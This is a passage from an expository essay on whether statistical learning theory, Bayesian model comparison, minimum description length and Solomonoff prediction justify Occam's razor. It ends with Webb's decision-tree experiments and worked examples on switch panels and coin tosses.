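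(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

After 370 examples, a 20-bit rule that fits them has a guaranteed error of at most 5 per cent, while a 100-bit rule that fits them has a guaranteed error of at most 20 per cent. This is the closest the counting argument comes to showing that simpler rules predict more accurately. Both figures are upper limits, so the 100-bit rule won't necessarily make four times as many mistakes.

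These numbers are upper limits on error, so they don't show that the 20-bit rule predicts better. The 100-bit rule could be exactly right and the 20-bit rule wrong 4 per cent of the time without violating either limit. The formula also holds for any code fixed before seeing the data. If the two rules' codeword lengths had been swapped, their guarantees would have been swapped too, although both rules would predict exactly as before. Choosing a code is therefore a bet on which rules will fit the data, and the guarantee is tighter when a rule that fits has a short codeword.

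### An argument for complex hypotheses

In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Herrmann turned Pearl's remark into a theorem very similar to the 1987 one. If interpreted the same way, it would justify preferring complex hypotheses. The 1987 theorem works by limiting the learner to a certain number of the simplest hypotheses. Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" algorithm considers the same number of hypotheses but takes the most complex ones available for inputs of a given length, and it needs no more examples.

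In Herrmann's own account, given in an earlier conference abstract, learning succeeds when the set of hypotheses is small enough and contains one that is approximately correct. He thinks the second requirement depends on an unstated assumption that the hypotheses in each set are similar enough for one of them to be close to the target, and that this assumption is "doing most of the work".

For the twenty-switch panel, the guarantee applies only if the learner finds a rule that fits the examples. Suppose a list contains 2²⁰ rules, short or long, and coin flips determine the lamp's correct answer for each setting. Each rule then has a 2⁻³⁷⁰ chance of agreeing with the labels of 370 different settings, so the chance that at least one rule on the list agrees with them all is at most 2⁻³⁵⁰. The learner will almost certainly find no such rule, and the guarantee won't apply. The formula gives the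 same number of examples for every list of this size, whether or not the list matches the actual lamp by containing a rule that fits it.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis object that Herrmann's algorithm is not well defined in general. Most ways of writing rules down have no longest description, because one can always add useless steps to a program, so the algorithm has no "most complex" hypothesis to start from. One could count only the shortest description of each rule, but for some classes finding it is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently.

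They also consider a version in which someone knows a minimum length for the target and includes every rule above that length, which is nearly all possible rules. With twenty switches, the formula would require about 14.5 million examples, fourteen times the number of settings on the panel.

Shalizi sympathizes with much of this reply but defends Herrmann on one point. In a remark attached to his note, he says that Anti-Occam algorithms seem to him well defined but dependent on how one represents the hypotheses, as the original Occam algorithms are. Keinath-Esmail and Louis don't think their objection defeats Herrmann's general argument. That argument needs only some small class chosen for a reason other than simplicity, and many such classes exist.

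Keinath-Esmail and Louis make a more interesting argument about where a search can begin. No description is shorter than zero bits, so a learner can start with the shortest descriptions and keep raising the length limit. The limit will eventually include the target, even if nobody knew anything about it in advance. A learner restricted to some other small class might never reach the target. They imagine a target whose serial number comes from a formula involving Ramanujan primes and the Riemann zeta function. A learner that tried only numbers of that form would need few examples, but nobody would build it without already knowing that the formula was relevant.

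The same reasoning answers Herrmann's charge about similarity. The original theorem lets the learner return hypotheses at least as long as the target, so the target is always among the candidates and no further assumption is needed to ensure that one of them fits.

But working through any list with a first item will also reach the target eventually, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree that any other discrete measure with a lowest value would work in principle. They consider description length convenient, and efficient because it keeps the early classes small. The number of examples needed also depends on the length of the target's description. A 20-bit target takes about 370 examples, but a lamp wired by coin flips has a description about as long as its table of answers, so the number needed is again 14.5 million.

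Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept this, and they agree with Herrmann that the theorem provides no epistemic justification for the razor, meaning no reason to think that a simpler hypothesis is more likely to be right. Louis, who also co-authored the network experiments by Mingard and colleagues, concedes this despite believing that a simplicity bias matters a great deal in practice. Both regard Occam algorithms as pragmatically useful when little is known about a problem. They dismiss the 1987 paper's remarks about the razor as "decorative prose", the sort of broad claim that specialists know not to take literally. That may be fair to the original authors, but Kearns and Vazirani repeated the claim in a textbook for students, who could hardly be expected to know that it wasn't meant literally.

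### Does learning imply compression?

Herrmann also complained that the theorem shows only that finding short hypotheses is enough for learning. Herrmann thought it would be more interesting to show that successful learning implies that a learner could find short hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out that such a result had existed since 1990.

The result uses a formal definition of an Occam algorithm. In Kearns and Vazirani's version, the algorithm must return a hypothesis that fits all m examples and whose length grows more slowly than m. Such a hypothesis compresses the labels, because it takes far fewer than m bits to write down and, together with the inputs, determines all m labels. A table that stores the examples also fits them, but it doesn't qualify because its length grows in proportion to m.

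In *On the necessity of Occam algorithms*, Board and Pitt (1992) proved that for classes of rules that are "closed under exception lists", an efficient PAC learner exists only if an Occam algorithm does. In such a class, reversing any rule's answer on a few chosen inputs gives another rule in the class that isn't much longer. Decision trees, Boolean formulas and computer programs all have this property.

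The proof runs the PAC learner on random draws from the training set, as if that set were the whole population. With 10,000 examples and a permitted error of 1 per cent, the learner will, with high probability, return a rule that is wrong on at most 100 of them. The proof then adds those mistakes to the rule as a list of exceptions. On the twenty-switch panel, each exception takes about 20 bits, so the list takes at most about 2,000. If the learner's rule is also short, the rule and the list together reproduce all 10,000 labels from far fewer than 10,000 bits. Board and Pitt make the permitted error fall as the training set grows, at a rate that keeps both the rule and its exceptions shorter than the data.

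They interpret this to mean that, for many classes, PAC learning is equivalent to data compression. Li, Tromp and Vitányi (2003), in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, later proved a version of the result based on Kolmogorov complexity that needs weaker assumptions. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, fixed a technical defect in the original result, where the limit on the output's complexity depended on δ, unlike in the standard definition.

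This equivalence doesn't mean that the learner predicts well because its rule is simple. In Board and Pitt's construction, the original learner is already accurate. Adding the exceptions makes its rule longer and, when there are far more possible inputs than examples, barely changes its predictions outside the training set. The theorem proves only that an Occam algorithm exists. Keinath-Esmail and Louis note that it doesn't show any benefit of using one over another PAC learner for the same class.

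### One parameter and unlimited capacity

The formula with ln N is useless for an infinite class, and most classes people use in practice are infinite. Even the rules "on when the temperature is above t" form an infinite class, since t can be any number. Learning theorists therefore replace ln N with the VC dimension. The temperature rules have a VC dimension of only 1, because none of them can give "on" for the lower of two temperatures and "off" for the higher.

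A class with few parameters can still have unlimited capacity. One example is the class of sine curves sin(αx), whose only parameter is α. Suppose an input is labeled 1 where the curve is positive and 0 where it is negative. For the three inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, every choice of labels has an α that produces it. This α is π times a total that starts at 1 and adds 10 if the first label is 0, 100 if the second is 0 and 1,000 if the third is 0.

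| Desired labels | α | sin(αx) at 0.1 | at 0.01 | at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 101π | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 11π | −0.31 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1111π | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.34 |

The recipe works for any number of inputs if the pattern continues with 0.0001, 0.00001 and so on. The class can therefore fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of inputs, so its VC dimension is infinite. The digits of α in effect store the labels, so this one parameter has to hold as much information as the data. Fitting a thousand labels this way gives no reason to trust the sine curve's prediction for the next input.

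People have drawn opposite conclusions from this example. Vladimir Vapnik, who co-invented the VC dimension, took Occam's razor to be a preference for few parameters and wrote that it was "misleading and perhaps should be discarded". Domingos argued instead that the VC dimension can't be a measure of simplicity, since it is infinite for such a simple class. Sterkenburg replies that the class is complex in a legitimate sense, because it can fit almost anything.

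In many familiar problems the different measures agree. Straight lines, for example, seem simpler than parabolas and have fewer parameters, and the class of lines has a lower capacity than the class that also includes parabolas. Sterkenburg suggests that if such cases are common, they could help explain why preferring simple hypotheses generally seems to be a good idea. He doesn't think they justify the preference, because the theory doesn't imply that simple hypotheses and low-capacity classes go together.

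### What a small class can and cannot do

Sterkenburg nevertheless thinks that learning theory supports a form of Occam's razor, as long as simplicity means the low capacity of a class. His argument starts from what he calls the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory. A class is learnable, in the sense that enough data will bring some learner close to the best hypothesis in the class whatever the distribution, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The number of examples needed grows with (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension, so a class with lower capacity has a better guarantee. (The ε is squared because this version no longer assumes that any hypothesis in the class is perfect.)

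He calls this a "means-ends" argument. Anyone who wants a strong guarantee should express what they know about a problem as a hypothesis class with the lowest capacity they can manage. The argument doesn't assume that the world is simple, and it concerns how people should state their assumptions rather than how they should choose between two rules that fit the data.

The guarantee for a low-capacity class limits only the estimation error, which is how much worse the chosen hypothesis is than the best one in the class. The chosen hypothesis's total error is the estimation error plus the approximation error, which is the error of that best hypothesis.

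Suppose the twenty-switch panel controls a staircase lamp that is on exactly when switches 2 and 3 differ, and all settings are equally common. The table bounds the average estimation error by √(ln N / 2n), a bound from Sterkenburg and Grünwald's defence of learning algorithms, with n = 1,000 examples.

| Class of rules | Number of rules | Error of best rule | Limit on estimation error | Limit on total error |
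|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Copy switch 1" only | 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Certain switches on, certain others off | 3.5 billion | 25% | 10.5% | 35.5% |
| The same, plus "switches i and j differ" | 3.5 billion + 190 | 0% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| "Switches i and j differ" only | 190 | 0% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

The class with a single rule has the best possible limit on estimation error but the worst limit on total error. Sterkenburg says that without some check, his argument would reduce to "useless advice" to choose a class with a VC dimension of 0. Prior knowledge provides that check. Someone who knows that electricians often wire two switches this way will add the 190 rules to the second class, even though this makes it larger. Someone who knows that the lamp is on a staircase can drop all the other rules and halve the limit on the error. This is the advantage Sterkenburg claims for small classes, and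 here it comes from prior knowledge of how the lamp is wired.

If the lamp instead came on only when switches 2 and 3 were both on, every rule in the smallest class, which did so well in the table, would have an error of at least 25 per cent. The class would still have the same capacity, and therefore the same limit on estimation error.

Sterkenburg admits that people's knowledge is often too vague to justify a class small enough for a useful guarantee. Structural risk minimization requires less knowledge. The user ranks several classes in advance, usually from lower to higher capacity, and the method trades off how well each class fits the data against a penalty for its capacity. In the staircase lamp example, the rules requiring certain switches to be on and others off would fit badly. With enough data, the method would select a class that includes "switches 2 and 3 differ", even if the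 user knew nothing about how the lamp was wired.

This lets the data correct an initial choice of class that was too simple, so it defends starting with simple classes better than the single-class argument does. But the user must supply the sequence of classes and their weights, and Sterkenburg counts these as assumptions too. If the staircase rules came after a billion other classes in the ranking, or were missing from it, a thousand examples might not be enough to learn them.

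## Can a prior that favours simplicity be justified without assuming a simple world?

Structural risk minimization requires weighting the classes of rules in advance. In Bayesian terms those weights are a prior, and the most direct way to build in Occam's razor is to give simpler hypotheses more weight. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and pioneer of Bayesian statistics, proposed doing this for physical laws written as differential equations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave each law a prior probability of 2^(−k), where k is the sum of the equation's order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. For example, changing a coefficient from 2 to 3 halves the law's prior.

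Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, objects that using a simplicity prior to justify a preference for simplicity begs the question, because anyone who starts by giving simple theories high probabilities will end up preferring them. The same procedure could produce a bias towards anything else, so it doesn't justify any particular bias. Kelly compares a fixed bias towards simplicity to a broken thermometer, which gives no information about the temperature because its reading never changes.

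To answer this charge, a defender of Occam's razor must derive the preference for simplicity from something other than a prior that already contains it.

### Equal priors and a penalty for flexibility

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, argues that Bayesian inference penalizes complex models even when nobody has a prior against them. Here a model is a whole family of hypotheses, such as "the coin has some unknown bias". By Bayes' rule, the odds between two models after seeing data D are

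P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)].

If the models start with equal priors, the first ratio on the right is 1 and only the second matters. It compares the probabilities that the two models gave to the data in advance. For a model with an adjustable parameter w, that probability (the "evidence") is an average over all the values w might have:

P(D|H) = ∫ P(D|w, H) P(w|H) dw.

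Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times. Under one model, the coin is fair, so every particular sequence of heads and tails has probability (½)¹⁰ = 1/1024. Under another, the coin has an unknown probability w of landing heads, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Averaging w^h (1 − w)^(10−h) over those values gives a probability of h!(10 − h)!/11! for a particular sequence with h heads.

With 5 heads, the probability of the observed sequence under the flexible model is 1/2772, so the ratio is 2772/1024, or about 2.7 to 1, in favour of the fair coin. With 9 heads, the probability is 1/110, and the ratio is 1024/110, or about 9.3 to 1, in favour of the flexible model.

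The flexible model gives each of the eleven possible numbers of heads in ten flips the same probability, about 9 per cent. The fair-coin model gives 5 heads a probability of about 25 per cent and 9 heads only 1 per cent. When 5 heads come up, the best setting of the flexible model (w = ½) fits exactly as well as the fair-coin model. The flexible model as a whole still gives that result a lower probability, because most of its weight was on other settings, which predicted the data badly.

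The penalty can be enormous. MacKay takes the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 and compares "add a whole number each time" with a rule that puts each number through a cubic formula containing three fractions to get the next. Both rules can produce the sequence exactly. But only one of the first rule's roughly 10,000 combinations of starting number and step produces it, and the second rule has vastly more settings that would have produced something else. If the two rules have equal prior probability, the simpler one ends up about forty million times more probable.

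MacKay admits that such figures depend on the probabilities each model assigns to its parameters, and says that Bayesians "make no apologies" for this because all inference needs assumptions. He thinks the details affect only the size of the penalty, but the coin example shows how much they can change it.

| How the flexible model spreads its probability | Odds after 5 heads in 10 | Odds after 9 heads in 10 |
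|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all biases from 0 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 for the fair coin | 9.3 to 1 for the flexible model |
| Evenly over biases from 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.07 to 1 for the fair coin | 1.4 to 1 for the flexible model |
| Half on a bias of 0.1, half on 0.9 | 165 to 1 for the fair coin | 20 to 1 for the flexible model |

The second model in the table has an adjustable parameter but is barely penalized for it. The hypothesis that the bias is exactly 0.9 has no adjustable parameter, just like the fair coin, yet after 5 heads it loses to the fair coin by 165 to 1, the same as the last model in the table. So the automatic penalty falls on models that gave the actual data little probability. Models with many parameters often do that, but only if whoever chose the prior spread its weight over parameter values that turn out to be wrong.

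The equal priors are a bigger problem. Kelly considers a simple theory that can be true in one way and a complex theory that can be true in k ways. If each theory gets half the prior, each version of the complex theory gets 1/(2k). When the data leave just the simple theory and one version of the complex one, the simple theory is k times as probable. Kelly replies that one could just as well give equal weight to every way the world might be, which would make the two remaining possibilities equally probable.

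In the three-switch lamp example, 16 of the 256 possible rules fit the four recorded settings, including "copy switch 1". Suppose that rule gets half the prior and the other 255 share the rest equally. After the four observations, "copy switch 1" is 17 times as probable as the other fifteen surviving rules combined. If all 256 rules instead start with equal weight, as in Wolpert's uniform average, its probability is only 1/16. But "on when switches 2 and 3 differ" also fits the record, and it would have the same 17 to 1 advantage if it had been given half the prior. The advantage goes to whichever rule someone treated as a theory in its own right, and people tend to do that for rules they find simple.

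A defender of MacKay can say that scientists don't choose their theories at random. "The coin is fair" deserves a large share of the prior because most coins are very nearly fair. This is a good reason, but it depends on knowledge about coins. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in an exchange with MacKay published as *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), would rather not compare models in this way at all. Instead of calculating, say, a 60 per cent probability that some coefficient is exactly zero, he prefers to keep the coefficient and shrink it continuously towards zero. For the coin, that would mean a single model whose prior puts most of its weight on biases near ½, which would make the assumption about coins explicit.

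### Counting bits

Minimum description length makes the same comparison in bits. It chooses the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), the bits needed to describe H plus the bits needed to describe the data D given H.

The ten tosses can also be compared by description length. Naming the model takes one bit in either case, so the totals here leave it out. With the fair-coin model, the sequence takes 10 bits. With the unknown-bias model, a sender can first give the number of heads, which takes log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits, and then say which of the sequences with that many heads occurred. There are 252 sequences with 5 heads, so the total is 3.46 + 7.98 = 11.44 bits, which is 1.44 bits longer than with the fair-coin model. There are only 10 sequences with 9 heads, so the total is 6.78 bits, which is 3.22 bits shorter. These differences are the base-2 logarithms of the earlier odds, since 2^1.44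 is about 2.7 and 2^3.22 is about 9.3. MacKay concludes that minimum description length, done with care, reproduces the Bayesian results and has no apparent advantage over them.

It also has the Bayesian problem. Domingos objected that any prior can be written as a code, so a short codeword is no evidence that a hypothesis is true. Kelly adds that the code for the data is a matter of convention too. His example is a laboratory instrument that reports colours as 0s and 1s. If the engineers had chosen a stranger pair of colour categories, a different set of observations would count as uniform.

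Something similar can happen with the coin. Suppose ten tosses alternate, starting with heads. Recorded in the usual way, they contain 5 heads, so the unknown-bias model needs 11.44 bits and gives the next toss an even chance of landing heads. The same tosses can also be recorded by writing down the first and then, for each later one, whether it differed from the toss before. All nine of these later outcomes are "different", so the same kind of model needs only 1 + log₂ 10 ≈ 4.3 bits and gives heads on the next toss a probability of 10/11.

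In *The Relationship Between Occam's Razor and Convergent Guessing*, Wolpert (1990) concluded from this kind of case that how well a learner generalizes depends only on what it guesses, so the length of its code or its number of parameters is irrelevant in itself. He applied this conclusion to minimum description length, among other schemes.

In the opening chapter of his textbook *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007), Peter Grünwald replies to the critics that the method is a strategy for limited data, not a claim that the truth is simple. The method also penalizes the complexity of whole models rather than of single hypotheses. Drawing on the same book, Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) notes that this differs from Solomonoff's theory.

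An example with two coins supports this reply. One coin lands heads half the time and the other 60 per cent of the time. The true model has two separate biases, and the simpler model, with one shared bias, is false. After n tosses of each coin, estimating each bias from its own coin gives an average squared error of 0.245/n. Pooling the tosses gives 0.1225/n + 0.0025, where the 0.0025 is the error from treating the coins as identical. With ten tosses of each, the false model's error is 0.015 and the true model's is 0.025. The false model has the lower error until there are 49 tosses of each coin.

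The strategy still chooses the more complex model when that model takes fewer bits. If the coins show 5 and 6 heads in ten tosses each, a shared bias takes 21.8 bits and separate biases take 22.6, so the strategy chooses a shared bias. If they show 1 and 9 heads, a shared bias takes 21.9 bits and separate biases take 13.6, so it chooses separate biases.

Kelly accepts the statistics behind this. He writes that even if God handed you the true theory, it might overfit, and you would predict better with an oversimplified one. But he objects that this doesn't help someone who wants to know which theory is true. Grünwald can agree, since he doesn't promise to identify the true theory.

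The question of generalization is about prediction, and there Grünwald's defence seems to do better than the Bayesian one. It justifies starting with simple models without assuming that the truth is simple, but it takes the list of models as given. Neither coin model can learn the alternating pattern from any number of tosses recorded in the usual way, so somebody has to add a model of that pattern to the list first.

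### Putting every program on the list

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer program could produce. His predictor receives a sequence of bits one at a time and uses this prior to give a probability for the next bit.

Solomonoff's prior is defined using a universal computer, one that can run any program, which reads a stream of input bits and writes a stream of output bits that it can never erase. If the input bits are coin flips, a given program of length L appears at the start with probability 2^(−L). The prior probability of a sequence x is the chance that the output begins with x. This equals the sum of 2^(−L) over all inputs that make the computer print x, excluding any that extend a shorter input that already does so. A predictor compares the prior probability of x followed by 1 with that of x followed by 0. The alternating coin tosses have a very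 short program, so the predictor would soon assign a high probability to the pattern continuing.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this predictor makes a limited total error. Its loss on each bit is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that actually came next, so an even bet has a loss of 1 bit and a confident mistake has a much larger one. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the true source, roughly the length of the shortest program that generates data the way the source does. The predictor's total expected loss is at most about K bits more than that of a predictor that knows the source, however long the sequence is.

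The proof uses the fact that the prior is a weighted sum over programs, one of which is the true source, with a weight of about 2^(−K). The prior therefore assigns any data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true source assigns them. Taking −log₂ of both sides turns this factor into K extra bits.

If the source is a deterministic 100-bit program, the predictor can give the correct next bit a probability of ½ or less at most about 100 times in total. The bound allows those failures to happen at any time.

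Solomonoff's predictor favours short programs, and it provably succeeds on every source in an extremely broad class, simple or not, which seems to be what the defender of Occam's razor wanted. But for a source with a billion-bit program, the bound is a billion bits. For a twenty-switch panel wired by coin flips, the guarantee would be no better than the loss from an even bet on every setting. The predictor therefore needs a simple world to succeed soon, though not to succeed eventually.

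### A very small free lunch

If all target functions are weighted equally, every learner does equally well on average on unseen inputs. One way to test Solomonoff's prior is to use it instead of equal weights. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that some learner then does better than chance on unseen inputs.

The result holds only under narrow conditions. The inputs are all n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. The learner has seen all but k of the labels, where k stays fixed as n grows. The probability of each target function is its Solomonoff prior, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Then, for large enough n, there is a learner whose expected error on the k unseen inputs is below ½.

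If every label so far is 1, the learner predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise it gives one constant answer, chosen so that its expected error is no worse than chance. The function "always 1" has such a short program that its prior probability stays above a fixed positive amount however large n gets. The other functions that fit a record of all 1s have to break the pattern at particular unseen inputs, and their probabilities shrink towards zero as n grows.

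With k = 4 and twenty switches, this learner would have seen 1,048,572 settings before predicting four, and the theorem leaves open whether twenty switches is enough or how far below ½ the error would be. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak". They also doubt that even the best learner would do well on a badly chosen training set. In one of their examples, the target copies the first of four bits, and the learner sees only the eight inputs that start with 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong about all the other eight, so they recommend choosing the training inputs at random.

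The theorem's weakness matters less than the source of its assumption. The theorem assumes that targets follow Solomonoff's prior, which makes simple targets common. Lattimore and Hutter defend this assumption by arguing, as Rao and colleagues did, that a uniform prior rules out learning from experience, and by appealing to Occam's razor. Their defence may persuade someone who already accepts the razor, but it can't be a reason to accept the razor.

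### What the proof assumes

In a 2016 article, Sterkenburg looks for the premise on which Solomonoff's proof depends. The proof requires the source of the data to be effective, which the literature calls a "mild constraint". This means that a computer can approximate the source's probabilities ever more closely from below, though there may be no way to compute how close the approximation is.

Sterkenburg uses a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter to show how much the argument for Occam's razor depends on this constraint. A predictor can be built by giving every effective source a positive weight, using any effective rule, and predicting with the weighted mixture. By the theorem, every such mixture is identical to Solomonoff's predictor on some universal computer, and every Solomonoff predictor is such a mixture. A Solomonoff predictor can therefore be described either as preferring short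 programs or as assuming that the source is effective. On the second description, the argument becomes the claim that predictors which assume an effective source do well if the source is effective.

The proof of the bound likewise uses the weight of the true source but not the reason it has that weight. For any countable list of sources and any prior that gives them all some weight, the total error is at most −log₂ of the true source's weight. If a prior gave a very long program a weight of 2^(−100), the bound for that program would be 100 bits.

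Sterkenburg sees little ground for assuming that the world is computable, even though this is a weaker assumption than simplicity. Computability concerns what we can calculate, and he quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who quipped that nature, as far as he knows, isn't under the same restrictions as statisticians.

In 2016 Sterkenburg thought it was better to apply the limits of computability to the prediction methods people can design. If all such methods must be effective, then Solomonoff's predictor would eventually do as well as any of them, whatever the world is like. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that this argument also fails, because the predictor is not itself a method that people could use.

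Solomonoff's predictor can't be computable, for a reason that goes back to an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can construct a computable sequence that it fails to learn. At each step, we compute the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and choose a bit to which it gives a probability of at most ½. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable, and another predictor that runs the program gets every bit right. The original predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above ½, so it doesn't learn the sequence. Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, so it can't be one of the computable predictors.

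Relaxing the requirement to effectiveness doesn't help, because a prediction is a ratio of two of Solomonoff's prior probabilities, and the ratio isn't effective even though the probabilities are. A computer can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right prediction, but they may get worse before they get better, and nobody can tell when to stop.

Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity contributes to the predictor's success. The predictor is guaranteed to succeed because its prior gives every effective source some fixed share of the weight. One can define the same set of priors without coin-flip inputs, and the guarantee still holds even though this definition no longer links high probability to short programs.

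### Which computer?

The prior still depends on the choice of universal computer. Suppose that on an ordinary one, the shortest program for "alternate heads and tails forever" has 10 bits. A second computer checks its first input bit. If the bit is 0, it prints ten alternating tosses and then tails forever. If the bit is 1, it runs the rest of the input as the ordinary computer would. The second computer is also universal, and Solomonoff's bound holds for it. But after ten alternating tosses, its prior gives tails forever a weight of ½ and endless alternation a weight of 2^(−11), a ratio of about a thousand to one.

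Defenders usually reply that such differences disappear as data accumulate. If the eleventh toss is heads, the odd program is ruled out and the two computers give the same predictions from then on. More generally, if the source is computable, predictors built on different computers all converge on its probabilities. Defenders answer the separate complaint that the predictor is uncomputable by saying that people can use computable approximations to it.

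Sven Neth (2023) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the two replies conflict, because computable approximations don't always converge. Putnam's construction suggests why. For any computable approximation there is a computable sequence that it never learns, and another approximation can have that sequence built in, so the two will disagree about it forever. Someone who keeps the ideal predictor can say that the choice of computer stops mattering in the end, but can't calculate its predictions. Switching to an approximation makes the predictions calculable, but removes the assurance that another starting point would eventually have led to the same ones.

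Lattimore and Hutter think the dependence is harmless in practice, since with more than about a thousand inputs the quirks disappear for "natural" universal computers. That may well be true of the computers anyone would actually choose. But no one has found a principled way to say which computers are natural, and the second computer above is unnatural mainly because we don't expect coins to behave like that. Solomonoff spent a long time looking for a universal computer that would free his theory from this choice, but in his later writings, as Sterkenburg recounts, he gave up and came to treat the choice as an unavoidable, subjective way of putting in prior information.

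## What did the decision-tree experiments of the 1990s show?

Solomonoff's theory doesn't specify which language should define simplicity. In practice, many machine learning researchers in the 1990s used decision trees and measured a tree's simplicity by counting its nodes. A node is either a test, such as "is the patient older than 40?", or a leaf, which gives the answer. With this measure, they could test Occam's razor (accuracy version) by comparing small and large trees that fit the same training data.

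The standard program for building trees was C4.5, which Ross Quinlan published in 1993. It starts with all the training cases and uses a measure based on information theory to pick the test that best separates the classes. It then repeats this within each resulting group until the tree fits the cases well enough. For a numerical attribute, each test compares the value with a threshold. C4.5 also makes a pruned version of the tree, cutting off a branch if, by a statistical estimate, this won't raise the error rate.

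### Adding branches where there are no data

Schaffer had found that pruning sometimes lowers accuracy, but a defender of the razor could blame the pruned tree's worse fit to the training data. Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, ruled out this explanation by adding nodes to trees without changing how they classified any training case. He was testing the claim that simpler trees predict more accurately, which he called the "Occam thesis". The added nodes had to change some predictions on other cases, because a longer tree that makes all the same predictions is exactly as accurate. For example, "aged 20 to 30 or 30 to 40" is longer than "aged 20 to 40" but covers the same people.

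Webb illustrates his method with ten training cases described by two numbers, A and B. The three positive cases have A at most 5, and the seven negative cases have A above 5, so C4.5 needs only one test, on A. All five cases with B above 5 are also negative, so no training case has both A at most 5 and B above 5. C4.5 labels that empty region positive only because it happened to test A.

His program, C4.5X, takes a finished tree and does the following at each leaf:

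1. For each numerical attribute, it finds values that could reach the leaf but lie beyond those of all the training cases there. At the leaf for A at most 5, B above 5 is such an empty stretch.
2. It goes back up the path to each earlier test and collects the training cases there that fall in the same stretch. At the top of the tree, this gives the five negative cases.
3. It scores each class by (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of cases collected and P is the number in that class. "Negative" scores 6/7, or about 0.86.
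4. It scores the leaf's current label in the same way, using the leaf's own cases. "Positive" scores 4/5, or 0.80. Since another class has a higher score, C4.5X replaces the leaf with the test "is B above 5?" and labels the empty corner negative.

No training case at the leaf falls in the relabelled region, so the tree's predictions on the training data stay the same. The procedure relies on what Webb calls the similarity assumption, that similar objects probably belong to the same class.

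Webb tested C4.5X on thirteen data sets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. He randomly split each one 100 times into 80 per cent training data and 20 per cent test data. The table gives average accuracy in per cent before and after C4.5X added branches. An asterisk marks a difference that Webb found statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Data set | Accuracy, unpruned trees | Accuracy, pruned trees | Nodes, pruned trees |
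|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94.1 → 94.4* | 95.1 → 95.2 | 19 → 33 |
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | 72.8 → 74.4* | 74.1 → 74.8* | 45 → 68 |
| Credit rating | 82.2 → 83.0* | 84.1 → 84.6* | 51 → 78 |
| Discordant results (thyroid) | 98.6 → 98.6* | 98.8 → 98.8* | 25 → 33 |
| Echocardiogram | 72.0 → 73.5* | 74.2 → 75.1 | 10 → 15 |
| Glass type | 74.0 → 75.3* | 74.4 → 75.4* | 37 → 61 |
| Hepatitis | 79.6 → 80.8* | 79.9 → 80.7* | 14 → 20 |
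| Heart disease (Hungarian) | 77.0 → 77.4 | 79.2 → 79.4 | 27 → 41 |
| Hypothyroid | 99.51 → 99.46* | 99.51 → 99.46* | 24 → 37 |
| Iris | 95.4 → 95.7* | 95.4 → 95.7 | 8 → 15 |
| New thyroid | 89.9 → 90.1 | 89.6 → 89.8 | 14 → 23 |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 70.2 → 71.3* | 72.2 → 72.8* | 112 → 164 |
| Sick euthyroid | 98.7 → 98.7 | 98.7 → 98.7 | 47 → 73 |

The trees grew by about half, and average accuracy rose on every data set except hypothyroid. Of the 26 comparisons, 15 showed a significant gain and two a significant loss. Webb had started with eleven data sets and added two more to try to learn why hypothyroid was the exception. These two covered the same thyroid patients but had a different class to predict, and the results on them didn't explain the exception.

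The gains are small, averaging about 0.7 percentage points for unpruned trees and 0.4 for pruned ones. The significance tests are also less decisive than they look, because the 100 splits of each data set reuse the same cases and so aren't independent. But gains in twelve of thirteen data sets would be unlikely if the extra branches made no difference, and under the Occam thesis the extra branches should have reduced accuracy.

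Webb writes that his results don't support complexity for its own sake, since C4.5X adds a branch only where the data support it. They also don't count against appropriate pruning. In his figures, pruning raised C4.5's average accuracy by about 0.9 points, so removing nodes helped more than adding them did. This gain isn't evidence for the Occam thesis, because pruning can change how a tree classifies its training cases, but it did give people reason to be satisfied with pruning. In a follow-up in 1997, Webb found that pruning and then adding branches gave the best accuracy overall. He argued that the two are not opposites, because pruning uses only the cases at one spot in the tree, while his method uses cases from elsewhere.

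Webb also accepts, as Domingos did, the version of the razor that favors simple hypotheses because they are easier to understand, communicate and use. He suggests that the accuracy version had seemed to work because simple rules tend to have other useful qualities, such as generality or a high prior probability.

### Every tree that fits

Two years before Webb's article, Murphy and Pazzani (*Exploring the Decision Forest*, 1994) used a massively parallel computer to build every decision tree that fit a training set, leaving out trees with tests that didn't divide the training cases. Their main target function had five true-or-false attributes and was true when X, Y and Z were all true or when A and B were both true. The smallest correct tree for it has eight tests. In each of 100 trials, they trained on 20 of the 32 possible inputs and tested on the other 12.

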